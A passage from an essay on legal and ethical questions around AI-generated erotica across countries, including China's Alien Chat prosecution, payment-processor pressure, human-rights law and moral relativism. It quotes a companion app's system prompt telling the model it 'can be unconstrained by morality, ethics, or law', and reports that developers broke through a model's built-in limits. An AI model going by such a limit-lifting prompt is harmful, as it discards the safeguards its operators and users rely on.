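National law led companies to treat one country differently, while payment firms led them to apply a single stricter standard that no country had voted for. Processors could block certain purchases only in some countries, because a card number shows which country the customer's bank is in. But they contract with a website as a whole, and it is simpler for them to threaten the entire account.

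British adults lost far more from Civitai's geoblock than other users lost from its new content rules, but they had more ways to object. Parliament passed the Act, Ofcom publishes its penalties, and voters can ask their representatives to change the law. An adult in Tokyo who wanted a picture that Civitai removed in April had no comparable body to complain to.

Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* explains that in Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies withdraw from a platform. Ofcom has to show that the platform is still breaking the law, and an unpaid fine is not enough. A payment company that withdraws on its own only needs to cite its contract.

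One clear benefit of the pressure from processors was that it pushed Civitai to restrict sexual images of real people in every country, which protected those people better than X's geoblock on Grok could. Payment firms therefore have a reason to insist on a worldwide minimum standard for images of real people. For fiction about consenting adults, they could accept whatever the law allows where the customer lives, as Mastercard says it already does. At present, an adult in London can use a credit card to prove her age to Steam, but the card network's rules help determine which of its adult games she can buy.

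## A Chinese criminal case over a companion chatbot

Civitai and JanitorAI risked fines and lost business, but in Shanghai two people were sentenced to prison because their companion chatbot, Alien Chat, wrote erotica for paying users. The city's No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld their sentences of four years and 18 months on 3 December 2026, according to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (刘, 2026), a Beijing News report that relies on a defendant's family. A defence lawyer reported the same result to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报, *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, 2026). The appeal court does not seem to have published its reasons.

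### What the app did

Alien Chat, an app that promised emotional companionship, opened in the spring of 2023. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) reports that users could invent a character or talk to one that another user had published. The conversations were private, but the app ranked the most popular characters and paid their creators in virtual currency when they attracted more chats. The replies came from a language model from outside China, which the company had connected in breach of Chinese rules. In less than a year the app gained 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and collected 3.63 million yuan (about €445,000) in fees.

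The case began with complaints from users, some of whom said that characters often steered conversations towards explicit sex they hadn't wanted, frequently with violence or domination. The case was therefore partly about unwanted content, which adults in London or Houston could also reasonably object to. In April 2024, police detained the developer and the operator, whom the press calls by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, and the service stopped.

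Police experts then examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They judged 3,618 of the chats (29 per cent) obscene, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene chat. The sample excluded the 92,000 people who never paid. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants, and they appealed.

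### Whether a private chat can be produced and disseminated

Article 363 of the Criminal Law lists producing and disseminating obscene articles for profit as alternative ways of committing one offence, with the same penalties, so the choice between them had little effect on the possible sentence. But 刘 recounts that police, prosecutors and judges kept changing their minds about which one applied to a chatbot. The table sets out the case against Wang.

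| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene articles for profit |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating them; illegal use of a network |
| Police hand the case to prosecutors | Producing them; illegal use of a network |
| Prosecutors take it to court | Disseminating them |
| Trial court convicts | Producing them |
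| Appeal court rules | Producing and disseminating them |

The trial court first had to decide whether there was an obscene "article". It held that the chat logs were electronic works and could qualify. This went only slightly beyond existing law, because the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecutor's office had applied the same offence to electronic articles and text messages in 2004.

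Dissemination was harder to establish. The defence argued that each chat was closed, between one user and a machine, and that nobody passed the text on. The trial court largely agreed, finding that the chats did not circulate and so lacked the typical features of dissemination, according to 經濟通's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026). It still thought the service did serious harm to society, given the number of obscene chats, the membership and the fees, and it convicted the defendants of production, which does not require the material to reach an audience.

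The appeal court added dissemination, and without its reasons the change can be read in two ways. The court may have decided that sending a reply to a single paying user is enough, much as an English court did with an internet chat between two people. Or it may have relied on the published characters and the popularity ranking, which helped to spread the material. The first reading is far worse for chatbot companies, because every explicit reply would count as dissemination, even on a service with no public features.

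### Who wrote the text

The defence also argued that the developers had not produced anything, because users and the model had written the chats together. This argument has some merit, since in role-play the user often chooses the characters and the scene and writes a good part of the dialogue.

The trial court answered that Wang and Li had designed the app to keep generating obscene material, and that its output was highly controllable and predictable. The sample only partly supports this. Nobody could have predicted the words of a given chat, and 71 per cent of the chats were not obscene. But 141 of the 150 paying users sampled had at least one obscene chat, so the operators could predict that nearly every paying customer would eventually get such material.

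A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained the same idea more fully in a case about pictures and sexual chat, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Six people had altered a model to hold sexual conversations and generate explicit images for paying users. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, defined production as giving form to an idea in obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it. Users chose characters and typed instructions, but only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the result. The court sentenced all six to prison, for terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

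On that definition, a user who plans a scene in detail has also conceived and arranged it. A court in Daye, Hubei province, took that view of a man who generated erotic novels with an AI tool and sold them online, and sentenced him to ten months for producing, selling and disseminating them. Chinese courts can evidently treat either the provider or the user as the producer, and in these cases they convicted whoever was making money. Nobody appears to have charged Alien Chat's users.

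The Supreme People's Court has since adopted a similar approach to civil disputes. In opinions of September 2026, it told courts to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users according to what each did, what measures they took and how much they profited (Chang Tsi & Partners, *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes*, 2026). The opinions do not govern criminal cases, but they make a Chinese court less likely to accept "the user asked for it" as a complete defence.

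Privacy may still reduce the sentence. Judge Zhu said that courts should distinguish public distribution from closed conversation, and material made in bulk from material made on request. She also warned against counting generated items mechanically, since a model can easily produce thousands. The 2004 rules rely on such counts. Two hundred obscene texts, or 10,000 yuan in fees, is enough to convict someone acting for profit. Five times either figure raises the sentencing range to three to ten years, and 25 times raises it to ten years or more.

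Alien Chat's 3,618 sampled chats were about 18 times the threshold for chats, while its fees were 363 times the threshold for income. Wang's four-year sentence fits the number of chats much better than the fees. The court did not fully apply the income rule, perhaps because the fees also paid for innocent conversations.

### Changing the instructions as proof of intent

The best evidence against the defendants was the app's system prompt. It included the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law", according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. The trial court treated these phrases as proof of intent.

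Wang's lawyer said Wang had changed the prompt to make the characters livelier and more human, to meet users' need for companionship. That could explain many of the edits, but hardly a line permitting explicit sex. 廖 (2026) reports in *陸網友「與AI聊色」* that the company had also advertised that the app could talk about sex. The company's review process checked only the characters' background descriptions, not what users and the model wrote to each other.

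The appeal judges adjourned the first hearing, in January 2026, to consider whether to hear from experts on how such models work. A second hearing followed in May. A model can produce sexual text that its operator never wanted, because a prompt influences its output without fully determining it. The defence needed the court to see this, but the unchanged sentences suggest that the point did not help much.

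In *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026), Wang Xiaohua, a law professor in Shanghai, says he wants stronger oversight of developers and operators. He also says companion apps should regulate their prompt settings during development.

Developers elsewhere can lawfully use the same technique, as OpenAI might have done for ChatGPT's adult mode. A prompt that allows erotica is an ordinary product setting in Britain or Texas but written evidence of a crime in China, so a company that keeps a separate prompt for each country must be sure that no user in China gets one that allows erotica.

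The Shanghai and Yuyao courts both stressed that the defendants had broken through a model's built-in limits. That leaves open how a court would treat a provider using a model like Grok, which writes erotica without any alteration. The provider would probably still lose, because China's 2023 measures hold providers responsible as producers of the content they generate, and a company that knowingly charges for erotica would struggle to deny intent. A company that forbids erotica and checks its output, but occasionally misses a scene, is in a much better position.

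### China's rules on human-like services

Chinese regulators also regulate companion chatbots in general. Five government departments issued interim measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), the measures mainly address the risk that a system that behaves like a person will make users emotionally dependent on it.

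The new measures changed little on sexual content. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited generating or spreading content that promotes obscenity, gambling or violence. The 2023 measures already banned obscene output, and departmental rules cannot permit what the Criminal Law forbids, so a companion service could not legally have offered erotica before July either.

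The measures had a much larger effect on companion chatbots themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, withdrew their companion apps. Some users suspected that the government wanted to raise the birth rate. According to Fortune, ByteDance sent its users to another of its apps, which offers personalised characters and stories. Other people tried to recover a lost partner by loading their old chat histories into a different service. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fortune she doubted that the rules would hold companion services back for long, because companies were already working on alternatives.

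These companies removed far more than erotica, as Civitai and JanitorAI did in Britain. Vague drafting may be part of the cause. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) support special regulation but criticise the measures for defining terms loosely and leaving it unclear which companies they bind. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help a company whose model runs inside someone else's companion app, as the foreign model did in Alien Chat.

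China and the United States also regulate intimacy with machines on different assumptions. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft rules with laws in New York and California. The American laws let users decide what form the relationship takes and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and expects developers to build social values into the product. An adult's choice of an erotic companion is therefore a private decision under the American laws, but under the Chinese approach it may itself be a sign that the user needs protection.

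### What happens if a developer follows this law, or ignores it

A developer that applied Chinese obscenity law worldwide would end AI erotica for its adult users everywhere, even in private chats. The adults in London, Houston and Tokyo would lose a story that their own law probably allows. They might lose milder material too, because police experts decide what is obscene after it has been produced, and a careful company would block anything close to obscene.

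Another problem with the strictest-country standard is that it is hard to limit to sexual content. China's 2023 measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. A company that adopted China's rule on sex because it was the strictest would have to explain why it did not adopt China's rule on politics for the same reason. It could answer that political speech matters more than erotica, but then it would be choosing rules by their merits rather than by strictness alone.

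If a company applied a single permissive standard and offered erotica to adults in China, its local staff could face the same charge as Wang and Li. An adults-only setting would not protect them, and prosecutors could use the company's published policy as evidence.

A geoblock protects a foreign company with no staff or servers in China, but it does less for one whose developers work there. Chinese police arrested all six Yuyao defendants even though they had launched their service on an overseas platform and taken payment in dollars. Chinese criminal law applies if any part of an offence happens in China, so a team in Shanghai that blocked Chinese users and sold erotica only to Americans might still be committing the offence of producing obscene articles for profit. A service with staff in a restrictive country therefore has to consider that country's law even if it blocks users there.

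A geoblock would stop the user in Shanghai from getting the story. If she uses a VPN, she may be breaking older rules that let police fine people up to 15,000 yuan for reaching the foreign internet through an unapproved channel, though police enforce these only occasionally. Reading the story is not in itself an offence under Article 363 or 364, but sending it to friends could count as dissemination.

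OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they can avoid this conflict. They do serve Indonesia, whose ban also covers written erotica, and India, where section 67 of the Information Technology Act punishes publishing or transmitting obscene material in electronic form with up to three years in prison for a first offence. The section is not limited to pictures, although a prosecution over a private story for one adult would be unusual.

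India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices there in 2025. Leaving would cost them a great deal, but police could arrest their local employees if they stay. In 2004, Indian police arrested Avnish Bajaj, the head of eBay's Indian subsidiary, because a user had offered an illegal sexual video for sale on the site. The Supreme Court ended the case against him in 2012. A company in that position could keep its assistant available and have it refuse only erotica, but if the refusals failed, employees in the country would bear much of the risk.

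## Is a worldwide standard moral imperialism?

An adult in Delhi who asks ChatGPT for an erotic story gets a refusal because of a rule OpenAI wrote in San Francisco. If OpenAI had released its adult mode worldwide, she might have got the story, but OpenAI would still have made the decision in San Francisco. Critics could call either outcome moral imperialism, in which a powerful party imposes its moral code on people who do not share it and had no say in it.

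The strength of the charge depends on four conditions. The company must have real power over what people can get, and its rule must express its own morals rather than its costs or its lawyers' advice. The people affected must disagree with the rule and have had no part in making it. OpenAI's refusal only partly meets these conditions. It shelved adult mode largely because of unreliable age checks, worried advisers and doubtful investors, and the adult in Delhi can try a smaller service or an open-weight model. But she had no say in the rule, as is true of almost any rule a company sets worldwide.

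### Two opposite complaints

Critics of social media usually complain that American companies export prudery. York (2021), in *Silicon Valley's puritanical war on sex*, describes how Tumblr, a blogging site, banned all sexual imagery in 2018. Tumblr had been a refuge for people whose sexual tastes or identities were outside the mainstream. Its chief executive said the site had to keep its "place in culture", and York asks, "But whose culture, exactly?" She also notes that LinkedIn forbids users to list sex work on their profiles, even where it is legal. She argues that when platforms filter out pornography, they also remove sexual health information and material about gay and transgender people.

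York gives better evidence of what these rules do than of why companies adopt them. She links Tumblr's ban to FOSTA, a 2018 American law against online sex trafficking, but Apple had also removed Tumblr's app a few weeks before the ban, after child abuse images were found on the site. Advertisers also wanted pages without sexual content, and uniform rules are easier to run. *Custodians of the Internet* quotes a Facebook vice president, Justin Osofsky, who accepted that an image may offend people in one part of the world but not another, but said that judging millions of posts a week case by case is hard. These motives are mostly not moral. Even so, people outside the United States had no vote on FOSTA and no influence over Apple, so York is right that what they could see was determined by somebody else's priorities.

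Governments have more often complained that the West exports permissiveness. In April 1993, Asian governments, including those of China and Indonesia, adopted the Bangkok Declaration, which accepted that human rights are universal but stressed the importance of "national and regional particularities" and of different cultural and religious backgrounds. The declaration did not mention pornography, but the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that offered erotica in Jakarta because American films may show bare breasts. KMWorld's *Local values of a global net* reports a related worry from Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and culture. He fears that a global network will make cultures more alike, and he blames the apps more than the internet itself.

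When the material is a private story, the charge of moral imperialism is stronger against a restrictive worldwide rule than a permissive one. A restrictive rule stops an adult who wants the story from getting it, while a permissive rule doesn't make an adult who dislikes erotica ask for any. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Ghana, argues in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006) that critics of cultural imperialism often treat people in poorer countries as blank slates, when in fact they interpret foreign television by their own values. A parent in Jakarta might reply that she cares about what her neighbours and grown-up children can get, because what people do in private gradually changes what everyone considers normal. She could be right, but a prediction about a whole society is much harder to establish than the fact that an AI refused a particular adult's request.

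### What people think of pornography

Both complaints assume that countries disagree about sexual morality, and they do. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in 25 countries in early 2025. In every country except India, interviewers asked whether viewing pornography was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table shows some of the answers alongside each country's law.

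| Country | Adults who call viewing pornography unacceptable | Law for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 85% | A ban on all pornography |
| Turkey | 69% | Authorities block pornography sites |
| Brazil | 68% | Legal |
| United States | 52% | Legal, with age checks in about half the states |
| South Korea | 50% | Distribution is a crime, and authorities block foreign sites |
| United Kingdom | 44% | Legal, with age checks |
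| Germany | 28% | Legal, with strict age checks |
| Japan | 20% | Legal if the publisher obscures the genitals |

A country's pornography laws only loosely reflect public opinion. Turks and Brazilians disapprove of pornography to almost the same extent, as do Americans and South Koreans, yet the laws within each pair are very different. Japan had the lowest disapproval of the 24 countries but restricts explicit pictures more than Germany does. A developer that followed a country's attitudes would therefore sometimes adopt a different rule from one that followed its law.

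Opinion is also divided inside most countries. In 16 of the 24, the smaller side made up at least 36 per cent of adults. In the United States, 52 per cent called viewing pornography wrong, 32 per cent said it was not a moral issue and 15 per cent found it acceptable (Pew Research Center, 2026). Women disapproved more than men in nearly every country. In Spain and South Korea the gap was 22 points, with most women and a minority of men calling it unacceptable. The gap between Spanish women and men is therefore larger than the 17-point gap between the national figures for Spain and Germany. Older people also tended to disapprove more than younger ones.

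Even when a large majority shares a view, many people may not. Indonesia has about 200 million adults, so the 15 per cent who did not call pornography unacceptable would number about 30 million, more than the population of Australia. That 15 per cent may include people who declined to answer or said that it depends.

The differences between countries may be smaller than they look, because Pew did not interview everyone in the same way. In nine countries, interviewers asked the question in person, and the figure was 54 per cent or more in all nine. In the other 15, people answered by phone or online, and the figure was never above 54 per cent. The nine are also more religious on the whole, which probably explains most of the gap. But people may be less willing to defend pornography to an interviewer in person than on a web form.

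People can also disapprove of something without wanting it banned. Evans and colleagues found that 90 per cent of Americans think extramarital affairs are wrong, yet New York repealed its law against adultery in 2024. And the question was about pornography in general, so nobody knows how many of the Indonesians who disapproved would object to a written story that only one adult reads.

### From "cultures differ" to "policy should follow borders"

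In philosophy, descriptive relativism is the claim that societies hold different moral beliefs, and Pew's figures support it. It doesn't follow that outsiders should leave each society's morals alone, though people often draw that conclusion.

In 1947, when the United Nations was preparing its declaration of human rights, the American Anthropological Association argued that cultural differences deserve respect because scientists have found no way to rank cultures. But without a way to rank cultures, scientists also can't show that a tolerant culture is better than an intolerant one. If one society believes it has a duty to spread its sexual morals abroad, the fact that other societies disagree doesn't by itself give it a reason to stop.

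A stronger form of relativism holds that "right" only means "right according to a particular society". Bernard Williams, in *Morality* (1972), pointed out that people who say this tend to add that it is wrong for anyone to interfere with other societies. This rule contradicts the theory because it doesn't depend on any society.

Relativists can still be tolerant, but they need a separate principle to justify tolerance. David Wong, in *Moral Relativity* (1984), proposes that nobody should interfere with other people's aims unless the interference could be justified to them if they were fully rational and informed. This principle applies to governments as well as foreign companies. An Indonesian official who blocks an adult's story interferes with her aims at least as much as a Californian who makes the story available does.

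Anyone who wants sexual policy to change at national borders has to defend several further claims:

- that each country has one culture, or at least one dominant view;
- that the country's law expresses that view;
- that the dominant view should bind adults who reject it, even in private;
- that a foreign company should do the enforcing.

The survey casts doubt on the idea that a country has one view, which its law expresses. The other two claims are about political authority and need a separate argument. The best one is that law has some authority because of how people make it, whatever their culture. An elected parliament can bind people who voted against it, and a foreign tourist in Jakarta has to obey Indonesian law. This is a decent argument for following a country's law, but it doesn't justify following a company's guess about the country's culture.

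OpenAI says in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that it wants local versions of its products to respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". Its Model Spec is stricter and lets local law, but not local custom, override the rule on erotica. The stricter approach is better here because a statute is public and a legislature can repeal it. If a company decides for itself that Indonesians or Arabic speakers would not want erotica, it takes on the power that critics of moral imperialism object to.

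### Who speaks for a culture

Indonesia's pornography law shows how hard it is to find one national view. While parliament debated the bill, people protested against it in Bali, Papua and other regions, where traditional dress, dance and sculpture often include nudity. After it passed in 2008, Bali's governor said his province could not carry it out. The law exempts customs and traditional rituals, but many Balinese thought it imposed the morals of the Muslim majority on a Hindu island. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2010. Maria Farida Indrati, the only woman on the court, was the only judge to dissent.

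The Bangkok Declaration met similar opposition. A few days before Asian governments adopted it, more than a hundred non-governmental organisations from Asia and the Pacific issued their own declaration. Like the governments, they claimed to speak for Asians, but they denied that campaigning for human rights intrudes on national sovereignty.

A law that a government defends as local is sometimes a foreign import. British officials wrote section 377 of the Indian Penal Code in 1860, and it made gay sex a crime for more than 150 years. India's Supreme Court struck it down for consenting adults in 2018. The judges held that "constitutional morality", meaning the values of liberty and equality in the constitution, must prevail over the moral views of the majority. A company that treated section 377 as an expression of Indian culture would have been enforcing Victorian English morals on Indians.

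Thoreson (2018), in *The Limits of Moral Limitations*, discusses constitutional morality. He argues that human-rights bodies have traditionally deferred to governments on moral questions, and that this deference becomes harder to defend as those bodies recognise sexual rights as human rights.

None of this makes a company a better representative than a government. Balinese voters lost, but they could vote, protest and go to court. OpenAI has tried to consult its users, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, which would be about five per country if they were spread evenly. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some rules where they did not. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. The survey probably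 improved the rules, but it did not give users the kind of say that voters have.

Some users are heavily outnumbered in their own countries and have no say in the decisions of an AI company in San Francisco. They have the most at stake, and neither their government nor the company can safely claim to speak for them.

### What human-rights law offers

For decades, courts and treaty bodies have considered how far a state may restrict expression to protect its own morals, and they have given two rather different answers.

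In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights gave states wide discretion to decide what their morals require. Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. English police seized the copies they found, and a court convicted him under the Obscene Publications Acts. The European Court found no uniform European conception of morals and reasoned that national authorities know their own societies better than an international judge does. It called the states' discretion a "margin of appreciation". It upheld the conviction by thirteen votes to one, although translations of the book circulated freely in most of the other member states.

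The judgment is less helpful to censors than this summary suggests. The Court gave particular weight to the age of the book's intended readers, who were 12 to 18. It held that freedom of expression also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", that any restriction must be proportionate, and that the Court would make the final decision. It added that the European Convention on Human Rights never requires a state to restrict expression.

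The police had stopped less than 10 per cent of the first edition, so the rest presumably reached many of the adolescents they wanted to protect. The dissenting judge, Hermann Mosler, thought a measure so unlikely to achieve its purpose could not be "necessary", an argument that also bears on geoblocks. In 2010 the Court limited what states may do to written erotica, in a case where Turkey had convicted the publisher of a translation of an explicit novel by the French poet Guillaume Apollinaire. It ruled that a state may not use its discretion to keep readers of a language from a work that belongs to Europe's literary heritage, a protection that a chatbot's story would not have.

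The UN Human Rights Committee gives states less room. Its 18 experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that Britain, the United States, Japan, India and Indonesia have all ratified. China has signed but not ratified it. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how the experts read the treaty's protection of expression, which extends to deeply offensive material and to anything online. States may restrict expression to protect public morals, but only if the restriction passes these tests:

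- It must be in a precise and public law. Traditional, religious or customary law is not enough.
- It must be necessary and proportionate, and no more intrusive than the available alternatives.
- The state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat.
- It must not discriminate.

The Committee adds that morals come from many social, philosophical and religious traditions, so limits meant to protect them must rest on "principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". It also refuses to give states any margin of appreciation, or leeway to judge for themselves which limits are necessary.

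The rule against relying on a single tradition may do little to protect AI erotica. Muslims, Christians and some feminists have all condemned pornography, so Indonesia could say that its law draws on several traditions. The Committee does not explain how many are enough. Proportionality is a greater obstacle for Indonesia, which would have to show what specific threat an adult poses by privately reading a story about invented people. If the aim is to protect children, an age check would be less intrusive than a ban. The Committee also objects to generic bans on whole sites, which counts against blocks like Indonesia's and Malaysia's on Grok's website and app.

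Governments can answer that the Committee has a tradition of its own. *Justifying blasphemy laws* makes this objection to the Committee's near-total rejection of such laws, arguing that a blasphemy law can be a proportionate response to a society's moral vision and that the Committee risks reading the treaty from an exclusively secular point of view. The same argument could be made about pornography. The reply is that Indonesia joined the treaty voluntarily in 2006. But the Committee's comments do not bind states as a court's judgment would, and Indonesia may not have expected in 2006 to be held to this reading.

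These rules apply to states, so a company may refuse to write erotica without violating the treaty, just as a bookshop may refuse to stock it. A developer can still use the rules to compare the laws it meets. It has more reason to follow a narrow, published ban that applies to all adults alike than a vague ban or one that singles out a minority.

### Four positions

Defenders of one permissive standard start from the interests of the adult who makes the request. Sam Altman's remark about the moral police reflects this view, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "allowing a lot of freedom" in how people use AI is part of OpenAI's mission. Defenders argue that a private story about invented adults harms nobody, and that a woman in Jakarta has the same interest in choosing what she reads as a woman in London. Opponents say that this lets a foreign company override a law that a parliament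 passed. A defender can reply that no majority is entitled to vote away someone's private reading. That answers the charge of imperialism well, but it doesn't protect the company's employees in Jakarta, who might go to prison, or a user who gets into trouble because of what she read. Although a company may take risks for a principle, it should hesitate to risk the freedom of its employees and users.

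A single restrictive standard can be defended on grounds other than prudery. Catharine MacKinnon, an American legal scholar, argues in *Only Words* (1993) that pornography is a practice of subordinating women rather than merely speech about them. India has had a law against the indecent representation of women since 1986, so this concern is not just Western. The survey also supports the case for restriction, since women disapprove of pornography more than men do almost everywhere. A cautious company can add that nobody yet knows how years of sexual role-play with a machine affect people.

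MacKinnon's claim that pornography teaches men to see women as inferior could apply to generated fiction, though researchers still disagree about the evidence for it. Her argument about harm to performers does not apply, because generated fiction has no performers to coerce or injure. Many women also write and read erotica. Canada's experience is a further warning. In 1992 its Supreme Court reinterpreted obscenity law around harm to women, and soon afterwards police charged a gay and lesbian bookshop in Toronto over a magazine of erotica by and for lesbians. Supporters of restriction could reply that police applied the rule badly, and that a company could forbid only scenes that make abuse attractive, but that company would no longer be forbidding all erotica. Caution about long-term effects is a better reason to delay an AI companion than to refuse permanently to write erotic short stories.

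The argument for letting rules vary by country, which Musk defended for Grok, is that it respects self-government. A company that leaves the question to national law need not claim any moral authority. But following local law sets no minimum standard. It treats an elected parliament's statute and a dictator's decree alike, and it protects a minority only as much as its government chooses. Supporters can answer that a company should follow only laws that are published, apply to everyone equally and actually cover the material. This is sensible, but it requires the company to judge laws by an outside standard, which it had hoped to avoid.

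That leaves individual choice within a worldwide minimum. The company forbids certain things everywhere, above all child abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent, and each adult decides about the rest. A religious conservative may rightly object that this isn't neutral, because treating sexual morality as a matter of personal taste is itself a liberal idea. But she can leave erotica switched off, so the arrangement still burdens her less than a ban would burden her neighbour, who would have no way to switch it on. The minimum is easier to justify across cultures than a view about erotica, because it protects people who never took part in the conversation.

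Letting individuals choose is the least imperialistic of the four options because it makes the fewest people live by someone else's view. If a country's law requires a company to add limits, the company should treat them as concessions to that law, not as a judgment about what people there ought to want.

### A love scene between two women

Suppose a woman lives in a country that bans pornography and punishes sex between women with prison. She asks a chatbot for a love scene between two adult women, which only she will read. She might want a scene that shows only a kiss, or an explicit one.

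| Position | Romantic scene | Explicit scene |
|---|---|---|
| One permissive standard | Writes it | Writes it |
| One restrictive standard | Writes it | Refuses, as it would for a man and a woman |
| Variation by country | Writes it, unless a law forbids depicting such relationships | Refuses because of the pornography ban |
| Individual choice within a minimum | Writes it | Writes it if she has switched erotica on, unless the company adds a local legal limit |

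All four positions start by allowing the romantic scene, because outlawing an act does not outlaw stories about it. Murder is a crime everywhere, for example, but detective novels are legal nearly everywhere. A company that refuses the scene because homosexuality is illegal in a country applies a stricter rule than that country's law does. A developer could easily cause this by accident by giving a model a general instruction to respect local law on homosexuality.

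Some countries do go further. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes the "promotion" of homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison, though it is unclear whether a private story counts as promotion. Public opinion in such countries is usually hostile to homosexuality. Evans and colleagues found that 80 per cent of Kenyans, 93 per cent of Indonesians and 96 per cent of Nigerians call it morally unacceptable.

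Even where public opinion is hostile, however, local institutions may be more accepting. In 2018 Kenya's film board banned *Rafiki*, a Kenyan film about two young women who fall in love. A High Court judge, Wilfrida Okwany, suspended the ban for a week so that the film could qualify for the Academy Awards. She was not convinced that Kenya was such a weak society that a film with a gay theme would shake its moral foundations. The Nairobi screenings sold out. A foreign company that refused such a story out of respect for Kenyan culture would have been siding with the film board against the Kenyan film-maker, judge and audience.

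If a model refuses to write a sex scene between two women, a developer can test for discrimination by changing one of them to a man. If the model then writes the scene, the refusal depended on sexual orientation. The UN Human Rights Committee considered a similar distinction in 2012, after a Russian court fined Irina Fedotova for displaying posters about homosexuality near a school. It ruled that the fine violated her rights because Russia had not justified treating expression about homosexuality differently. The pornography ban is easier to defend on this point because it forbids the explicit scene whoever the characters are.

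How complicit the company is depends on which law it applies. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), suggest judging complicity by factors such as how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, and whether they know what they are contributing to. If a company refuses the romantic scene under a law aimed at lesbians, it is seriously complicit by all of these measures. The company's own software, rather than an official, detects and refuses the woman's request, so the state could hardly enforce the law in private conversations without the company.

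The company would answer that if it disobeys, the state may block the whole service, and she will lose its help with everything else, perhaps including questions about her safety that she can't ask anyone she knows. The state could also arrest the company's local staff. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) ask companies to obey national law and, where it conflicts with human rights, to honour those rights as far as they can. Under these principles, the company would limit the chatbot's refusals to what the law clearly requires, challenge the demand if a court will hear the case, and keep the rest of the service open.

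It would also mean telling her why her request was refused, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires of ChatGPT. A plain notice shows her that the refusal comes from the state's law, not the company's opinion of her. It may also warn her that the request is risky, which a vague "I can't help with that" would not.

A company that allows erotica avoids helping the state censor a user, but it can do her more harm in another way, because its servers may keep a record of what she asked for. Yahoo supplied account information that helped Chinese police identify the journalist Shi Tao, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. A chat log containing a love scene between two women, linked to the user's phone number and payment card, could be evidence against her, and a refused request also leaves a record.

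Whichever rule the company adopts, it therefore has a duty to protect her data. It should locate her by the least revealing method that works, let her use the service without giving her name, delete sexual conversations quickly and store none of them in her country. If the government demands that it report users who make such requests, the company should refuse, and leave the country if it has to, because losing a chatbot would harm her much less than being identified to the police.
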